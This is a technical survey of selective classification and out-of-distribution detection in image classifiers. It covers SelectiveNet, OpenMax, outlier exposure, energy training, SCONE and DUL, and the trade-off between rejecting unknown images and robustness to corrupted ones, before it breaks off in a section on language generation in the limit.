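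In 2023, Feng and colleagues argued that SelectiveNet and similar methods did well because their training produced classifiers that generalized better, not because of their selection heads. When they used the classifier's own class scores instead of the selection heads to decide which images to decline, results improved significantly on all datasets and at all coverage levels, without extra computation. Adding a training term based on entropy, a measure of how widely the network spreads probability across classes, improved the results further. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* lists their softmax-based score among the best reported methods. So training a network to decline can make it better at recognition, and much of its advantage in declining can come from that improvement.

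SelectiveNet may still become worse at classifying the images it rejects. Geifman and El-Yaniv plotted the internal features of SelectiveNet and an ordinary network in two dimensions. The ordinary network kept the classes fairly well separated even among rejected images, while SelectiveNet mixed rejected airplanes, ships and birds together. They suggested that SelectiveNet doesn't use capacity to distinguish rejected images. Making the networks trained for lower coverage classify every image would show whether this reduced their accuracy. The reported error rate at 100% coverage can't show this, because it is the same for every method.

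### Classes that the network has never seen

A confidence threshold that catches mistakes among known classes may not catch an image of a deer shown to a network trained only on vehicles. Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, and *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes how networks often assign such an image to one of them with high confidence.

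Scheirer and colleagues formalized open-set recognition in 2013, before deep networks dominated the field. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), Bendale and Boult found that a softmax threshold helped somewhat with unknown objects but did not solve the problem of "fooling images", which look meaningless to people but receive confident labels. Their alternative, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class to a finished network:

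1. For each known class, average the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far those images lie from their class average, and fit a statistical distribution to the largest distances.
3. For a new image, reduce the logits of the leading classes according to how extreme its distance from each average is.
4. Give the amount removed to the unknown class, and apply softmax to all the classes, including the new one.

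The system rejects the image if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest class probability is too low. Later methods generated artificial examples of unknown classes or trained distance measures. Most papers on these methods reported large improvements over a plain softmax threshold.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, questioned whether these improvements came from the methods themselves. A stronger classifier might fit the known classes too closely and become worse at noticing unknown ones. To test this, they trained a small network in three ways: ordinary classification training, a distance-based method called ARPL, and a version of ARPL that also generates confusing examples. They used standard image collections, leaving some classes out of each, such as four of CIFAR-10's ten and 180 of TinyImageNet's 200, and repeated each experiment with five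 different choices of known classes.

Detection performance is the chance that a random image from a known class scores higher than a random image from an unknown class, so 50% is no better than guessing. Its correlation with accuracy on known classes was 0.95, but that figure combines datasets of very different difficulty. Classification and detection are both easier on handwritten digits than on TinyImageNet, which would produce a correlation even if better training on a given dataset did not improve detection.

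Their ImageNet experiment avoids this problem by comparing many networks on the same 1,000 known classes. They selected 1,000 unknown classes close in meaning to the known ones and 1,000 distant ones. The correlation was 0.88 for the close classes and 0.63 for the distant ones. Within the ResNet family, where the networks differ mainly in size, it was at least 0.99 for both. Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks tend to have more trustworthy confidence, which makes low confidence a better sign of an unknown class. This is plausible, but the theory they cite concerns inputs from the training distribution, and unknown classes lie outside it.

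They then changed the training directly. They trained the ordinary classifier for longer, varied its training images more and used a better schedule of learning rates, among other standard improvements. They also replaced the highest softmax probability with the highest logit as the score. These are the detection results, in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, as earlier papers reported it | 67.7 | 57.7 |
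| ARPL with confusing examples, as published | 91.0 | 78.2 |
| The same method with the better training | 93.9 | 82.5 |
| Plain classifier with the better training, softmax score | 90.1 | 82.7 |
| Plain classifier with the better training, logit score | 93.6 | 83.0 |

With improved training, the plain classifier scored an average of 15.6 points above the earlier figures across six benchmarks. The specialized method, given the same training, had an average only 0.03 points different. Much of the apparent progress in rejecting unknown classes had come from better general training, which earlier papers had not given the plain classifier. For these networks, learning to recognize known classes better was largely the same task as learning to reject unknown ones.

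### A harder test of new classes

In older benchmarks, a network might learn to recognize airplanes, cars, ships and trucks and then have to reject bees and babies, which it could do by reacting to differences in color or texture. Vaze and colleagues therefore built the Semantic Shift Benchmark from ImageNet and from collections of bird species, car models and aircraft types. In the bird collection, each image has labels for 312 visible attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They trained the network on 100 species and graded the rest by how many attributes they shared with a known species. ImageNet contains some of the "unknown" birds, so they pretrained the network on pictures of places instead.

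The plain classifier was 86.2% accurate on known birds. Its detection rate for unknown species was 88.3% for easy ones and 79.3% for hard ones, compared with 83.5% and 75.5% for improved ARPL. On ImageNet its rates were 78.7% and 72.8%, slightly below ARPL's. Detection depended far more on how similar the unknown classes were to the known ones than on how many there were. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 reduced detection by only about 0.6 points, while choosing similar classes reduced it by five or six.

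The benchmark also includes a score for the share of known images that a system both labels correctly and accepts, averaged over thresholds that accept anywhere from none to all of the unknown images. Subtracting this score from ordinary accuracy gives the average share of known images that the system labels correctly but rejects. For the plain classifier on birds, that share is about 6% when the unknown species are easy to tell from the known ones and 13% when they are hard. On ImageNet, it is about 12% for easy unknown classes and 15% for hard ones. A better classifier can therefore improve both recognition and rejection and still have to withhold many right answers to keep out similar unknown classes.

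### Noticing what is missing

A detector trained on vehicles could flag a deer as unknown because it finds something new, such as antlers, or because it finds no familiar features, such as wheels. Dietterich and Guyer argued in 2022 that deep networks detect unknown classes by the absence of familiar features. They called this the familiarity hypothesis. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses the term familiarity score for any number, such as the highest softmax probability, used to rank images by whether they seem to belong to a known class.

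The hypothesis fits how these networks learn. Training on vehicles rewards a network for detecting wheels and windshields but not antlers, so a deer should produce only weak activity in the network's features. Vaze and colleagues cite earlier findings that images of unknown classes do produce features of smaller magnitude. Softmax removes much of this information because it depends only on the differences between logits. That would explain why, on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, the highest logit detected unknown classes better than the highest probability did. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv had similarly found that handwritten digits a network correctly labeled "8" activated the relevant units much more strongly than digits it mistook for an 8.

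If the hypothesis is right, these detectors should fail in predictable ways. A picture of a deer beside a car contains all the features of a car, so it will score high and the detector will miss the deer. An unknown bird that shares most of its visible features with a known species will also score high. The results on the hard bird species agree with this, although any detector should find similar classes harder. The opposite error occurs when snow or an obstacle hides part of a familiar car, which weakens its features and lowers the score, so the system may withhold a correct label.

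This last failure matters most for extrapolation. Better training can teach the network to recognize a wheel under snow, which raises the car's score without raising the deer's. But it helps less when an unknown class differs in features that the network was never rewarded for learning, as with the airplane shown to a network trained only to tell cats from dogs.

### Accurate networks with poor confidence

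A network can also become more accurate without becoming better at identifying its own mistakes. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers on known classes. They measured how well each network ranked its answers by confidence, using the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. Accuracy and ranking were usually strongly correlated within a family of similar networks, but the direction depended on the family. Larger, more accurate networks ranked their answers better in the DLA family but worse in the XCiT family.

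The best network, with a ranking score of 88.5%, was ViT-L/16-384, a vision transformer (a model that processes an image as a sequence of small patches). One vision transformer reached 95% accuracy when it answered 80% of images, and 99% when it answered 47%. In 2017, ResNet-50 had to reject about half of all images to reach 95%. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 95% however few images it answered, because too many of its most confident answers were wrong. A smaller vision transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM, had lower overall accuracy than EfficientNet but exceeded 95% whenever it answered fewer than half of the images. The smaller transformer was therefore the better choice for a user who would accept few answers if they were reliable, though EfficientNet was better for a user who wanted an answer for every image.

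Differences in training explain part of this. Label smoothing trains the network to assign a little probability to every wrong class, which usually improves accuracy. But Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, show that it reduces the highest logit more when the network is probably right than when it is probably wrong. This brings the scores of right and wrong answers closer together, which harms their ranking but not the network's ability to recognize classes. Xia and colleagues recovered the lost performance by normalizing the logits after training. Vaze and colleagues included label smoothing among their improvements, so a training method that helps with unknown classes overall may include a step that makes mistakes on known classes harder to detect.

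Other training choices improve the ranking. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed in only one part of their training. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate another's outputs, gave the largest typical gain. It worked even when the imitated network ranked its own answers much worse, and the researchers could not explain why.

They also found that temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, T, chosen after training, usually improved ranking. It never changes the winning class, but it can change how images rank by top probability. Suppose the top logit for one image leads a single rival by 1, and the top logit for another leads ten rivals by 3 each. At T = 1 the top probabilities are 73% and 67%, so the first image ranks higher. At T = 0.5 they become 88% and 98%, and the order reverses. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* treats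 this dependence on scale as a weakness of softmax scores and proposes scores based on the margins between raw logits.

### The gap that remained in 2025

Rabanser and Papernot examined in 2025 why real classifiers fall short of the upper bound that a perfect ranking would reach. They prove that the shortfall at any coverage is at most the sum of five terms:

- noise, meaning that even the best possible classifier would be uncertain about some images
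- limits on what the network can represent
- errors in the ranking of its answers
- chance variation in a finite test set
- imperfect optimization and changes in the test distribution

Only the noise is unavoidable, so the list helps identify what more training or better data could achieve. Making a network more expressive reduced the shortfall in their experiments, as expected if recognition and rejection improve together. They found that temperature scaling barely helps, which conflicts with the stronger claim by Galil and colleagues, who tested many more networks. Both groups found that scaling can reorder images. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most. Such an ensemble usually improves accuracy too, so improving rejection again did not require giving up recognition.

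Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small additional network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features, to test whether those features contain information about mistakes that the confidence scores lack. On CIFAR-10, the network predicted errors barely better than the classifier's own confidence did. On the more difficult CIFAR-100 and on car models, it predicted ordinary classifiers' errors considerably better than their confidence did. The gain was much smaller for the ensembles. An ordinary classifier's confidence can therefore rank its predictions by reliability less accurately than its internal features would allow.

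Rabanser and Papernot found that selection got worse on unfamiliar images. The shortfall grew with the severity of the noise, blur, simulated weather and other distortions they added to CIFAR-10 images, and it was also larger when a cancer detector received images from a different hospital. Both are cases of covariate shift. Part of the increase may reflect lower accuracy, because a classifier that makes more errors has more of them to rank wrongly. Whatever the cause, a threshold that kept errors low on familiar images lets more through on unfamiliar ones.

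### Larger pretrained models

The close correlation that Vaze and colleagues found does not always hold for larger pretrained models. In their ImageNet experiment, a vision transformer departed from the trend. Its pretraining had included categories that the test treated as unknown, which probably helped it detect them. The same problem arises with any model pretrained on a very broad collection of images, since few everyday objects are new to it.

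More pretraining data doesn't reliably improve confidence estimates. Galil and colleagues cite Plex L, a large vision transformer designed for good uncertainty estimates and pretrained on 4 billion images. Its ranking score was 87.7%, below the 88.5% of the smaller ViT-L/16-384, which had seen far fewer images. Some transformers with excellent ranking scores had no pretraining. The best vision transformers also led in detecting unknown classes, but Galil and colleagues could not identify which part of the models' training was responsible.

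Rabanser and Papernot extended the comparison to two sizes of Gemma 3, an open-weight language model, on multiple-choice questions. The shortfall in this table is the area between the model's accuracy-coverage curve and the upper bound:

| Model and test | Accuracy when answering everything | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 |
| 12 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 |
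| 4 billion parameters, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 |
| 12 billion parameters, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 |

The larger model has a smaller shortfall on both tests, but it also makes fewer errors that could be ranked above right answers. If a model with accuracy a ranked its answers at random, the shortfall would be −a · ln a. On ARC-Challenge that equals 0.324 for the smaller model and 0.257 for the larger one, and each model's actual shortfall is about 35% of its random figure. On MMLU the share is about 35% for the smaller model and 37% for the larger one. By this measure, the larger model is no better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. It can still answer more questions at a given error rate because it gets many more of its answers right.

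## Image classifiers trained to reject outliers

Training a classifier only on known classes does not directly teach it to be uncertain about unknown ones. Developers can teach this by adding outliers to the training data, meaning images that belong to none of the known classes. Classifiers trained this way reject far more unknown images, even from collections not used in training. But many become worse at recognizing known objects in noisy pictures. Their accuracy drops even when they must label every image, so they have lost some ability to recognize these objects and are not just rejecting more of them.

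### Two ways to train on outliers

Both common methods minimize a sum of two terms:

L = L_known + λ · L_outlier

L_known is the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right class, averaged over the labeled images. The weight λ determines how much the outliers count.

In outlier exposure, which *Position* (2026) credits to Hendrycks and colleagues, the network learns to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees an outlier. With K classes, the loss for one outlier is

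L_outlier = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_K) / K

With ten classes, this loss is lowest when the network gives every class 10%, where it equals ln 10, or about 2.30. If the network gives one class 91% and each of the others 1%, the loss is 4.15. After training, an image counts as unknown if its highest class probability is low.

Energy training uses the logits z₁ to z_K directly. The energy of an image is

E = −ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

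so large logits make it strongly negative. Developers choose two limits, for example −25 and −7. Training then penalizes known images with energy above −25 and outliers with energy below −7, in proportion to the square of the distance from the limit. In principle, this doesn't force the network to be unsure which known class an outlier resembles. An outlier with one logit of 6.9 and nine logits of zero satisfies the limit of −7, although softmax gives the leading class 99%.

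POEM, a refinement of energy training, concentrates on the outliers that are hardest to tell from known images. In the experiments below, it selected 50,000 training outliers from a pool of 400,000.

### What the training does to noisy images

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, measured the side effects of these methods. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from ImageNet-RC, a collection of about 1.28 million shrunken photographs. For each classifier, they set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and counted how many unknown images also passed. The unknown images came from six other collections, including house numbers, textures and scenes. They also added random (Gaussian) noise to the CIFAR-10 test images and measured the accuracy of the classifier's top label. These are the results, in percent:

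| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on noisy images | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 96.11 | 87.35 | 41.96 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.04 | 72.57 | 6.63 |
| Energy training | 96.10 | 79.03 | 3.61 |
| POEM | 94.32 | 78.89 | 3.32 |

With outlier exposure, the classifier correctly labeled about 148 fewer noisy images per 1,000. The drop on ordinary images was less than one per 1,000, so testing only on those would have missed the damage. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy under noise fell from 55.95% to 45.48% with outlier exposure and to 42.18% with POEM.

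The training causes the damage, not the act of rejecting images. Scoring images by energy with the plain CIFAR-10 classifier, without retraining it, reduced the share of unknown images accepted from 42% to 32% and changed no labels. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares methods that go slightly further by adjusting a finished network's internal activity. On average, these methods also preserved accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. But outlier training usually improves detection much more than they do, which is why developers accept the damage or try to reduce it.

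### How much weight the outliers need

Zhang and colleagues also varied λ. Errors here are wrong top labels on noisy CIFAR-10 images, and all figures except the weights are percentages:

| Weight, outlier exposure | Errors | Unknown images accepted | Weight, energy training | Errors | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.55 | 35.15 | 0 | 9.55 | 20.57 |
| 0.0005 | 13.58 | 8.36 | 0.0001 | 9.46 | 14.69 |
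| 0.005 | 15.48 | 6.37 | 0.001 | 10.32 | 13.54 |
| 0.05 | 17.97 | 5.71 | 0.01 | 16.43 | 8.15 |
| 0.5 | 18.53 | 5.60 | 0.1 | 24.38 | 6.11 |

The error rate at zero weight is 9.55%, while that of the plain classifier in the main comparison is 12.65%, so the error rates at different weights can be compared only with one another.

With outlier exposure, the smallest weight achieves about nine tenths of the improvement in detection. The model mislabels 4 more of every 100 noisy images and rejects 27 more of every 100 unknown images. Raising the weight a thousandfold makes it mislabel another 5 noisy images per 100 and reject only 3 more unknown ones. With energy training, the smallest weight achieves about 40% of the improvement with no loss of accuracy, but raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.1 adds 14 points of error and improves detection by 7 points. The main comparison used the highest weight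 in each sweep, 0.5 for outlier exposure and 0.1 for energy training, so some of the accuracy loss in that comparison was avoidable.

### The damage depends on the outliers

Gaussian noise is only one form of covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 15 kinds of corruption and a second outlier collection, TIN-597, which has fewer classes. The table shows error rates for a selection of corruptions and the average over all 15, in percent:

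| Corruption | Known classes only | Outlier exposure, ImageNet-RC | Outlier exposure, TIN-597 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 42.4 | 82.0 | 52.0 |
| Impulse noise | 44.1 | 70.9 | 56.5 |
| Snow | 14.4 | 22.4 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 18.6 | 21.4 | 41.3 |
| Fog | 9.6 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| Changed contrast | 18.2 | 17.0 | 16.4 |
| Average of all 15 | 23.6 | 32.4 | 30.0 |

The averages are similar, but the two outlier collections raised the error rate under different kinds of image corruption. ImageNet-RC nearly doubled it under glass blur, while TIN-597 more than doubled it under JPEG compression. Perhaps the network learned to treat some visual feature of the outliers, such as compression artifacts, as a sign that an image was unknown, and then became less confident about images of known objects with the same feature. Neither collection reduced accuracy when the contrast changed.

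Li and colleagues found the same kind of harm in a separate test. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TIN-597 outliers and tested it on corrupted images and on two other photograph collections with the same classes. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10%. It also noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues had not seen that drop with this method, perhaps because they fine-tuned an already trained classifier for only 20 passes through the data.

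The choice of outliers also limits what the classifier learns to reject. In Li and colleagues' experiment, detection improved on most of the unknown collections but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. They also trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an extra "unknown" class. The network then recognized bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters or mice, which resemble the known classes more.

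Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, describe this as overfitting to the outliers and prove that a more diverse outlier set lowers an upper bound on detection errors. Because diverse outliers are hard to collect, they create new ones by blending pairs of existing outliers. Their theory covers only detection. Greater diversity could worsen a conflict with extrapolation, because a broader set is more likely to include something that resembles a noisy picture of a known object. The results of Zhang and colleagues partly fit this worry, since with outlier exposure, energy training and POEM, the more diverse ImageNet-RC gave better detection than TIN-597 but lower accuracy under Gaussian noise.

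### The sensitive-robust theorem

Zhang and colleagues call the conflict the "sensitive-robust dilemma" and support it with a theorem about outlier exposure. In slightly simplified notation, it is

L_noisy ≥ C − √2 · mean(√(L_outlier − ln K)) − 2d

L_noisy is the cross-entropy loss on noisy images of known classes, and the mean is over unknown test images. C is a constant, and d measures how differently networks can behave on noisy and on unknown images. As training succeeds, L_outlier approaches its minimum of ln K and the middle term approaches zero. If d is also small, L_noisy can't fall much below C.

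The proof has three steps. A low outlier loss means the network's predictions on unknown images are nearly uniform. If d is small, its predictions on noisy images must also be nearly uniform. Such a prediction is far from the correct one, which gives all the probability to one class.

The theorem bounds cross-entropy, not accuracy, so it does not prove that accuracy must fall. Suppose a network gives the right class a probability of 19% and each of nine others 9% on every noisy image. It is nearly as unsure as it can be, and its cross-entropy is 1.66, but its top label is always right. Such a network would be too cautious but would have lost no ability. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that training to reject outliers only makes networks withhold right answers. Only the experiments show that real networks also mislabel images they would otherwise have labeled correctly.

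The condition on d is also demanding. For each pair of networks of the chosen design, one subtracts how much their predictions differ on unknown images from how much they differ on noisy images, and d is the largest result, which can be as high as 1. For ten classes with unambiguous labels, the constant C in the proof is at most 0.8, so if d is 0.4 or more, the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at least zero, which is always true. Large networks are flexible enough that some pair probably agrees on nearly all unknown images and disagrees on many noisy ones, which would make d large. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption of a small d by pointing out that some unknown images closely resemble known ones. That resemblance makes detection hard, but it doesn't keep d small for the whole collection.

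The theorem doesn't cover energy training, which Zhang and colleagues analyze less formally. Raising an outlier's energy requires lowering its logits, and gradient descent lowers the largest logit fastest. This tends to even out the logits, making predictions more uncertain even though the loss doesn't require uncertainty. After energy training with ImageNet-RC, the average entropy of predictions on noisy CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.11 to 1.05, where 2.30 would be complete uncertainty. With TIN-597, it rose only to 0.14, yet accuracy still fell from 87.35% to 83.67%. Such a small rise in uncertainty can't easily explain that drop, so the training may also have damaged the features the network uses to recognize noisy objects.

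### Learning from unlabeled images in deployment

If the conflict arises because the network responds similarly to noisy and unknown images, training it on both kinds might help. A deployed classifier receives a free but unlabeled mixture of ordinary, shifted and unknown images. WOODS, a method from 2022, trains on such mixtures but assumes that they contain only ordinary and unknown images. It rejects as many images in the mixture as possible, while rejecting no more than a set share of the labeled known images and keeping the classification loss below a limit.

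Bai and colleagues tested a mixture that also contained noisy images. It was 50% noisy CIFAR-10 images, 40% ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 10% house numbers, which served as the unknown class. A classifier trained only on known classes was 75.05% accurate on noisy images. WOODS reduced this to 52.76%, outlier exposure to 37.61% and energy training to 20.74%. Random guessing would have achieved 10%. All three methods accepted only 1% to 2% of the house numbers, but they also treated the noisy pictures of known objects as outliers, so the classifiers learned not to recognize them.

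Their own method, SCONE, adds a margin to WOODS. The detector rejects images with energy above zero, and SCONE requires most labeled known images to have energy below a negative number η. This pushes the boundary away from the known images and leaves room for noisy versions of them on the accepted side. The choice of η moves the classifier between the two goals:

| Margin η | Accuracy on noisy images | House numbers accepted |
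|---|---|---|
| None (WOODS) | 52.76% | 2.11% |
| −2 | 58.47% | 3.19% |
| −10 | 84.69% | 10.86% |
| −20 | 84.57% | 19.04% |

At η = −10, SCONE was more accurate and accepted fewer house numbers than the plain classifier with an energy score, which was 75.05% accurate and accepted 35.59% of house numbers. The comparison favors SCONE because it trained on the same kinds of noise and outliers as in the test. Its advantage also varied across datasets. When the unknown images were scenes from the Places365 collection, SCONE accepted 37.56% of them, only slightly fewer than the plain classifier's 40.14%. On 100 ImageNet classes, SCONE was much more accurate on noisy images than WOODS, 65.34% against 44.46%, but accepted 27.13% of unknown images, compared with 10.50% for WOODS.

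Bai and colleagues also prove that, with two classes, a large enough margin guarantees the right label for noisy images whose features are close to those of a known image. But in the proof's simplified classifier, the two logits always add up to zero, so the energy is never above −ln 2 and the detector never rejects anything. The proof therefore doesn't show how a classifier can extrapolate and also reject unknown images.

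A further test shows that the conflict isn't inevitable. When Bai and colleagues removed the noisy images from the mixture, WOODS reached 76.44% accuracy on noisy images, slightly above the plain classifier, and accepted only 1.18% of house numbers, so learning to reject house numbers apparently doesn't interfere with recognizing objects in noisy images. But with the much broader ImageNet-RC outliers, Zhang and colleagues found that WOODS reduced accuracy on noisy images from 87.35% to 80.14%.

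They also tested SCONE, which fell to 78.80%. But they withheld the noisy deployment images it was designed to use, so the result shows that SCONE needs suitable data, not that it fails when it has that data.

Later methods also learn from deployment data. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) extends SCONE to images that change gradually over time. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) adjusts the detector during use, keeping one reference point for known images and another for unknown ones. On corrupted ImageNet images, its average rate of accepting unknown images was 40 percentage points lower than that of the next best method.

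### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues propose Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL) to avoid the trade-off without deployment data. Outlier exposure uses the same probabilities to choose a label and to signal that an image is unknown, so strengthening that signal can interfere with the choice of label. DUL uses a different quantity for each task.

A DUL network produces a positive number α for each class, and a class's probability is its α divided by the sum of all the αs. With three classes, outputs of (90, 5, 5) and (9, 0.5, 0.5) both give the first class a probability of 90%. But the smaller total indicates less confidence that 90% is right, much as a rate based on 10 cases is less certain than one based on 100. Zhang and colleagues call this doubt about the probabilities distributional uncertainty, and it can rise while the probabilities themselves stay the same.

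DUL starts from a finished classifier and adds two terms to the usual loss for known images. For each outlier, these are

λ · max(0, h₀ + m − h) + γ · KL(p, p₀)

Here h is the distributional uncertainty, h₀ is its value before fine-tuning, and m is the required increase. The KL term measures how far the class probabilities p have moved from the original ones, p₀. The theory requires only that the entropy of p stay the same, but the KL term penalizes any change in the probabilities.

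With ImageNet-RC outliers, DUL was 88.01% accurate on noisy CIFAR-10 images, about the same as the plain classifier's 87.35%, and accepted 5.89% of unknown images. Zhang and colleagues also added the KL term to the older methods:

| Training | Accuracy on noisy images | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 72.57% | 6.63% |
| Outlier exposure with KL term | 87.41% | 29.56% |
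| Energy training | 79.03% | 3.61% |
| Energy training with KL term | 87.45% | 6.17% |
| DUL | 88.01% | 5.89% |

The KL term conflicts with outlier exposure, which needs the probabilities to change, so most of the detection gain disappears. Energy training doesn't have this conflict and performs almost as well as DUL, though its accuracy on ordinary images falls by about one point. This suggests that much of DUL's success comes from preserving the original classifier's predictions, and less from its particular measure of uncertainty.

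An earlier Bayesian method, DPN, also raises distributional uncertainty but makes the class probabilities uniform as well. With ImageNet-RC outliers, DPN did fairly well, reaching 85.52% accuracy under noise and accepting 4.28% of unknown images. With TIN-597, these figures worsened to 79.23% and 17.27%. DUL was more consistent, at 87.93% and 6.87%.

DUL also preserves accuracy under corruptions other than Gaussian noise. Its average error rate over the 15 corruptions was 23.71% with ImageNet-RC outliers, compared with 23.64% for the plain classifier. On CIFAR-100, DUL was slightly more accurate than the plain classifier under noise (56.27% versus 55.95%) and accepted far fewer unknown images (12.49% versus 74.63%).

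On ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, there was little conflict between rejecting outliers and generalizing. With outliers from the other 800 classes, outlier exposure reduced accuracy on noisy images only from 74.84% to 74.75%, and it made slightly fewer errors than the plain classifier over the 15 corruptions. But it also brought little benefit. It accepted 53.62% of unknown images, while the plain classifier accepted 51.62% when it used its highest logit as the score. DUL had the best results, with 75.59% accuracy and 49.14% of unknown images accepted, but these gains are small for a method that requires extra data and training.

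DUL may also reject images that it would label correctly, and these measures don't count those rejections. Its detector rejects images with high distributional uncertainty, and noise raises that uncertainty for known objects too. On Zhang and colleagues' scale, the average uncertainty for CIFAR-10 images rose from −21.2 without noise to −17.0 with moderate noise and −14.6 with strong noise. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images could therefore reject many noisy ones that the classifier labels correctly. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that detectors should flag shifted images that the classifier can't label reliably. That is a good reason to reject heavily corrupted images, but not to reject images when the classifier labels 88% of them correctly.

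### Large pretrained vision models

Large pretrained models have already seen a great variety of images, so they may have less need for training on outliers. Li and colleagues tested DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. With its top probability as the score, the model accepted 56% of images from unknown classes close to ImageNet's, while ResNet-50 accepted 77%. DINOv2's features still didn't separate all the classes. Even a linear classifier trained on both known and unknown images ranked more than 5% of pairs wrongly.

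Fine-tuning vision-language models to detect outliers can undo some of the benefit of pretraining. One such model, CLIP, labels an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". Developers often adapt it by adjusting its internal representations of those texts while leaving the network unchanged. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptation for outlier detection worked on the classes used for tuning, but made detection worse when the known images came from other classes or had other styles. The paper attributes this to overfitting and to forgetting what the model learned in pretraining.

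Their remedy resembles DUL's in penalizing text representations for moving away from the pretrained ones. It uses background-only crops of the training photographs as outliers, so it needs no separate outlier collection. After tuning on ImageNet, the model's rate of accepting unknown images was lower than its closest competitor's, by 5.44 percentage points with new known classes and 16.77 points with new styles. These figures measure how well detection carries over to new conditions, not how accurately the model labels images under those conditions.

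Some tests of outlier detection penalize models for generalizing correctly. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that giving CLIP more training examples of known classes didn't consistently improve detection, and suggests that better generalization makes the model overconfident. But the outliers in this experiment included sketches and other unusual pictures of ImageNet's own classes, which a model that generalizes well should recognize.

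*ΔEnergy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tunes CLIP without using any outliers and aims to improve both outlier detection and generalization. It scores an image by how much its energy changes when its similarity to the best-matching labels is set to zero. Known images usually match one label strongly, so their energy changes more than that of outliers. During tuning, the method trains the model to give similar results whether it uses all of an image's features or only those that contribute most to the best match. The other features often represent the background. The paper reports gains of 10% to 25% in detection ranking over recent methods and better accuracy on shifted images.

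Its theory supports detection and extrapolation unequally. The detection theorem assumes that known images match their best label more closely than unknown images match theirs, and that assumption already provides most of what a detector needs. The extrapolation argument applies when a shift changes an image's features only slightly, so it offers more assurance about a small change of style than about a corruption like glass blur, which the CIFAR-10 classifiers handled much worse after outlier exposure.

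## Proofs about language models: errors, variety and guessing

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so it can be cautious only by declining to choose, but a language model composes text and can also keep to a narrow range of safe statements. Such a model might never produce a false statement but still leave out most true ones. Theorists have proved that a learner that sees only examples of valid text often can't produce the full range of valid text without sometimes producing invalid text. A separate series of theorems shows that a model trained to imitate text will get some rare facts wrong unless abstentions are more common in its output than in that text.

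### Producing valid strings from an unknown language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, treat a language as an infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. The proofs also work with whole numbers in place of strings. An adversary picks the true language, K, from a list of candidates that the learner knows, then shows the learner one string of K at a time. The strings can come in any order, as long as every one appears eventually. After each example, the learner must output a string of its own. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to K and has not yet appeared among the examples. The learner gets no feedback on its outputs, and it can't abstain.

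Suppose that K is either the set of all integers or the set of all integers from −n upward, for some whole number n ≥ 0. If the lowest example so far is −4, every candidate that fits the examples contains −4 and everything above it, so the learner can output any unseen number above −4 without risk of error. This strategy is the agreement policy of El-Yaniv and Wiener, applied to producing strings instead of labeling them.

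The learner never errs, but it loses variety. If K is the set of all integers, infinitely many valid numbers lie below −4, and the learner won't output any of them until the adversary goes lower. Even after a million examples, it will still leave out the infinitely many valid numbers below the lowest one it has seen. The learner also can't discover that K is the set of all integers, because any finite set of examples fits "from −n upward" for a large enough n. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identifying the true language is impossible in general, and Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which collections of candidates make it possible.

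Generating is much easier than naming. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can succeed with every countable collection, meaning one whose candidates can be put in a numbered list. The agreement policy is not enough. Suppose each candidate is an arithmetic progression plus some finite set of extra numbers. All the examples so far could be extras, so no new number is certain to be valid. But the learner can continue the pattern of the two largest examples, such as by answering 54 after 40 and 47. Once both of those examples are larger than every extra, this is always right. The learner may err many times before then, and it gets no signal when its errors have stopped.

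The general method, which *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes, has three steps after t examples:

1. Take the first t candidates on the list and discard those that lack one of the examples.
2. Go down the remaining list, and keep a candidate only if it lies inside every remaining candidate before it.
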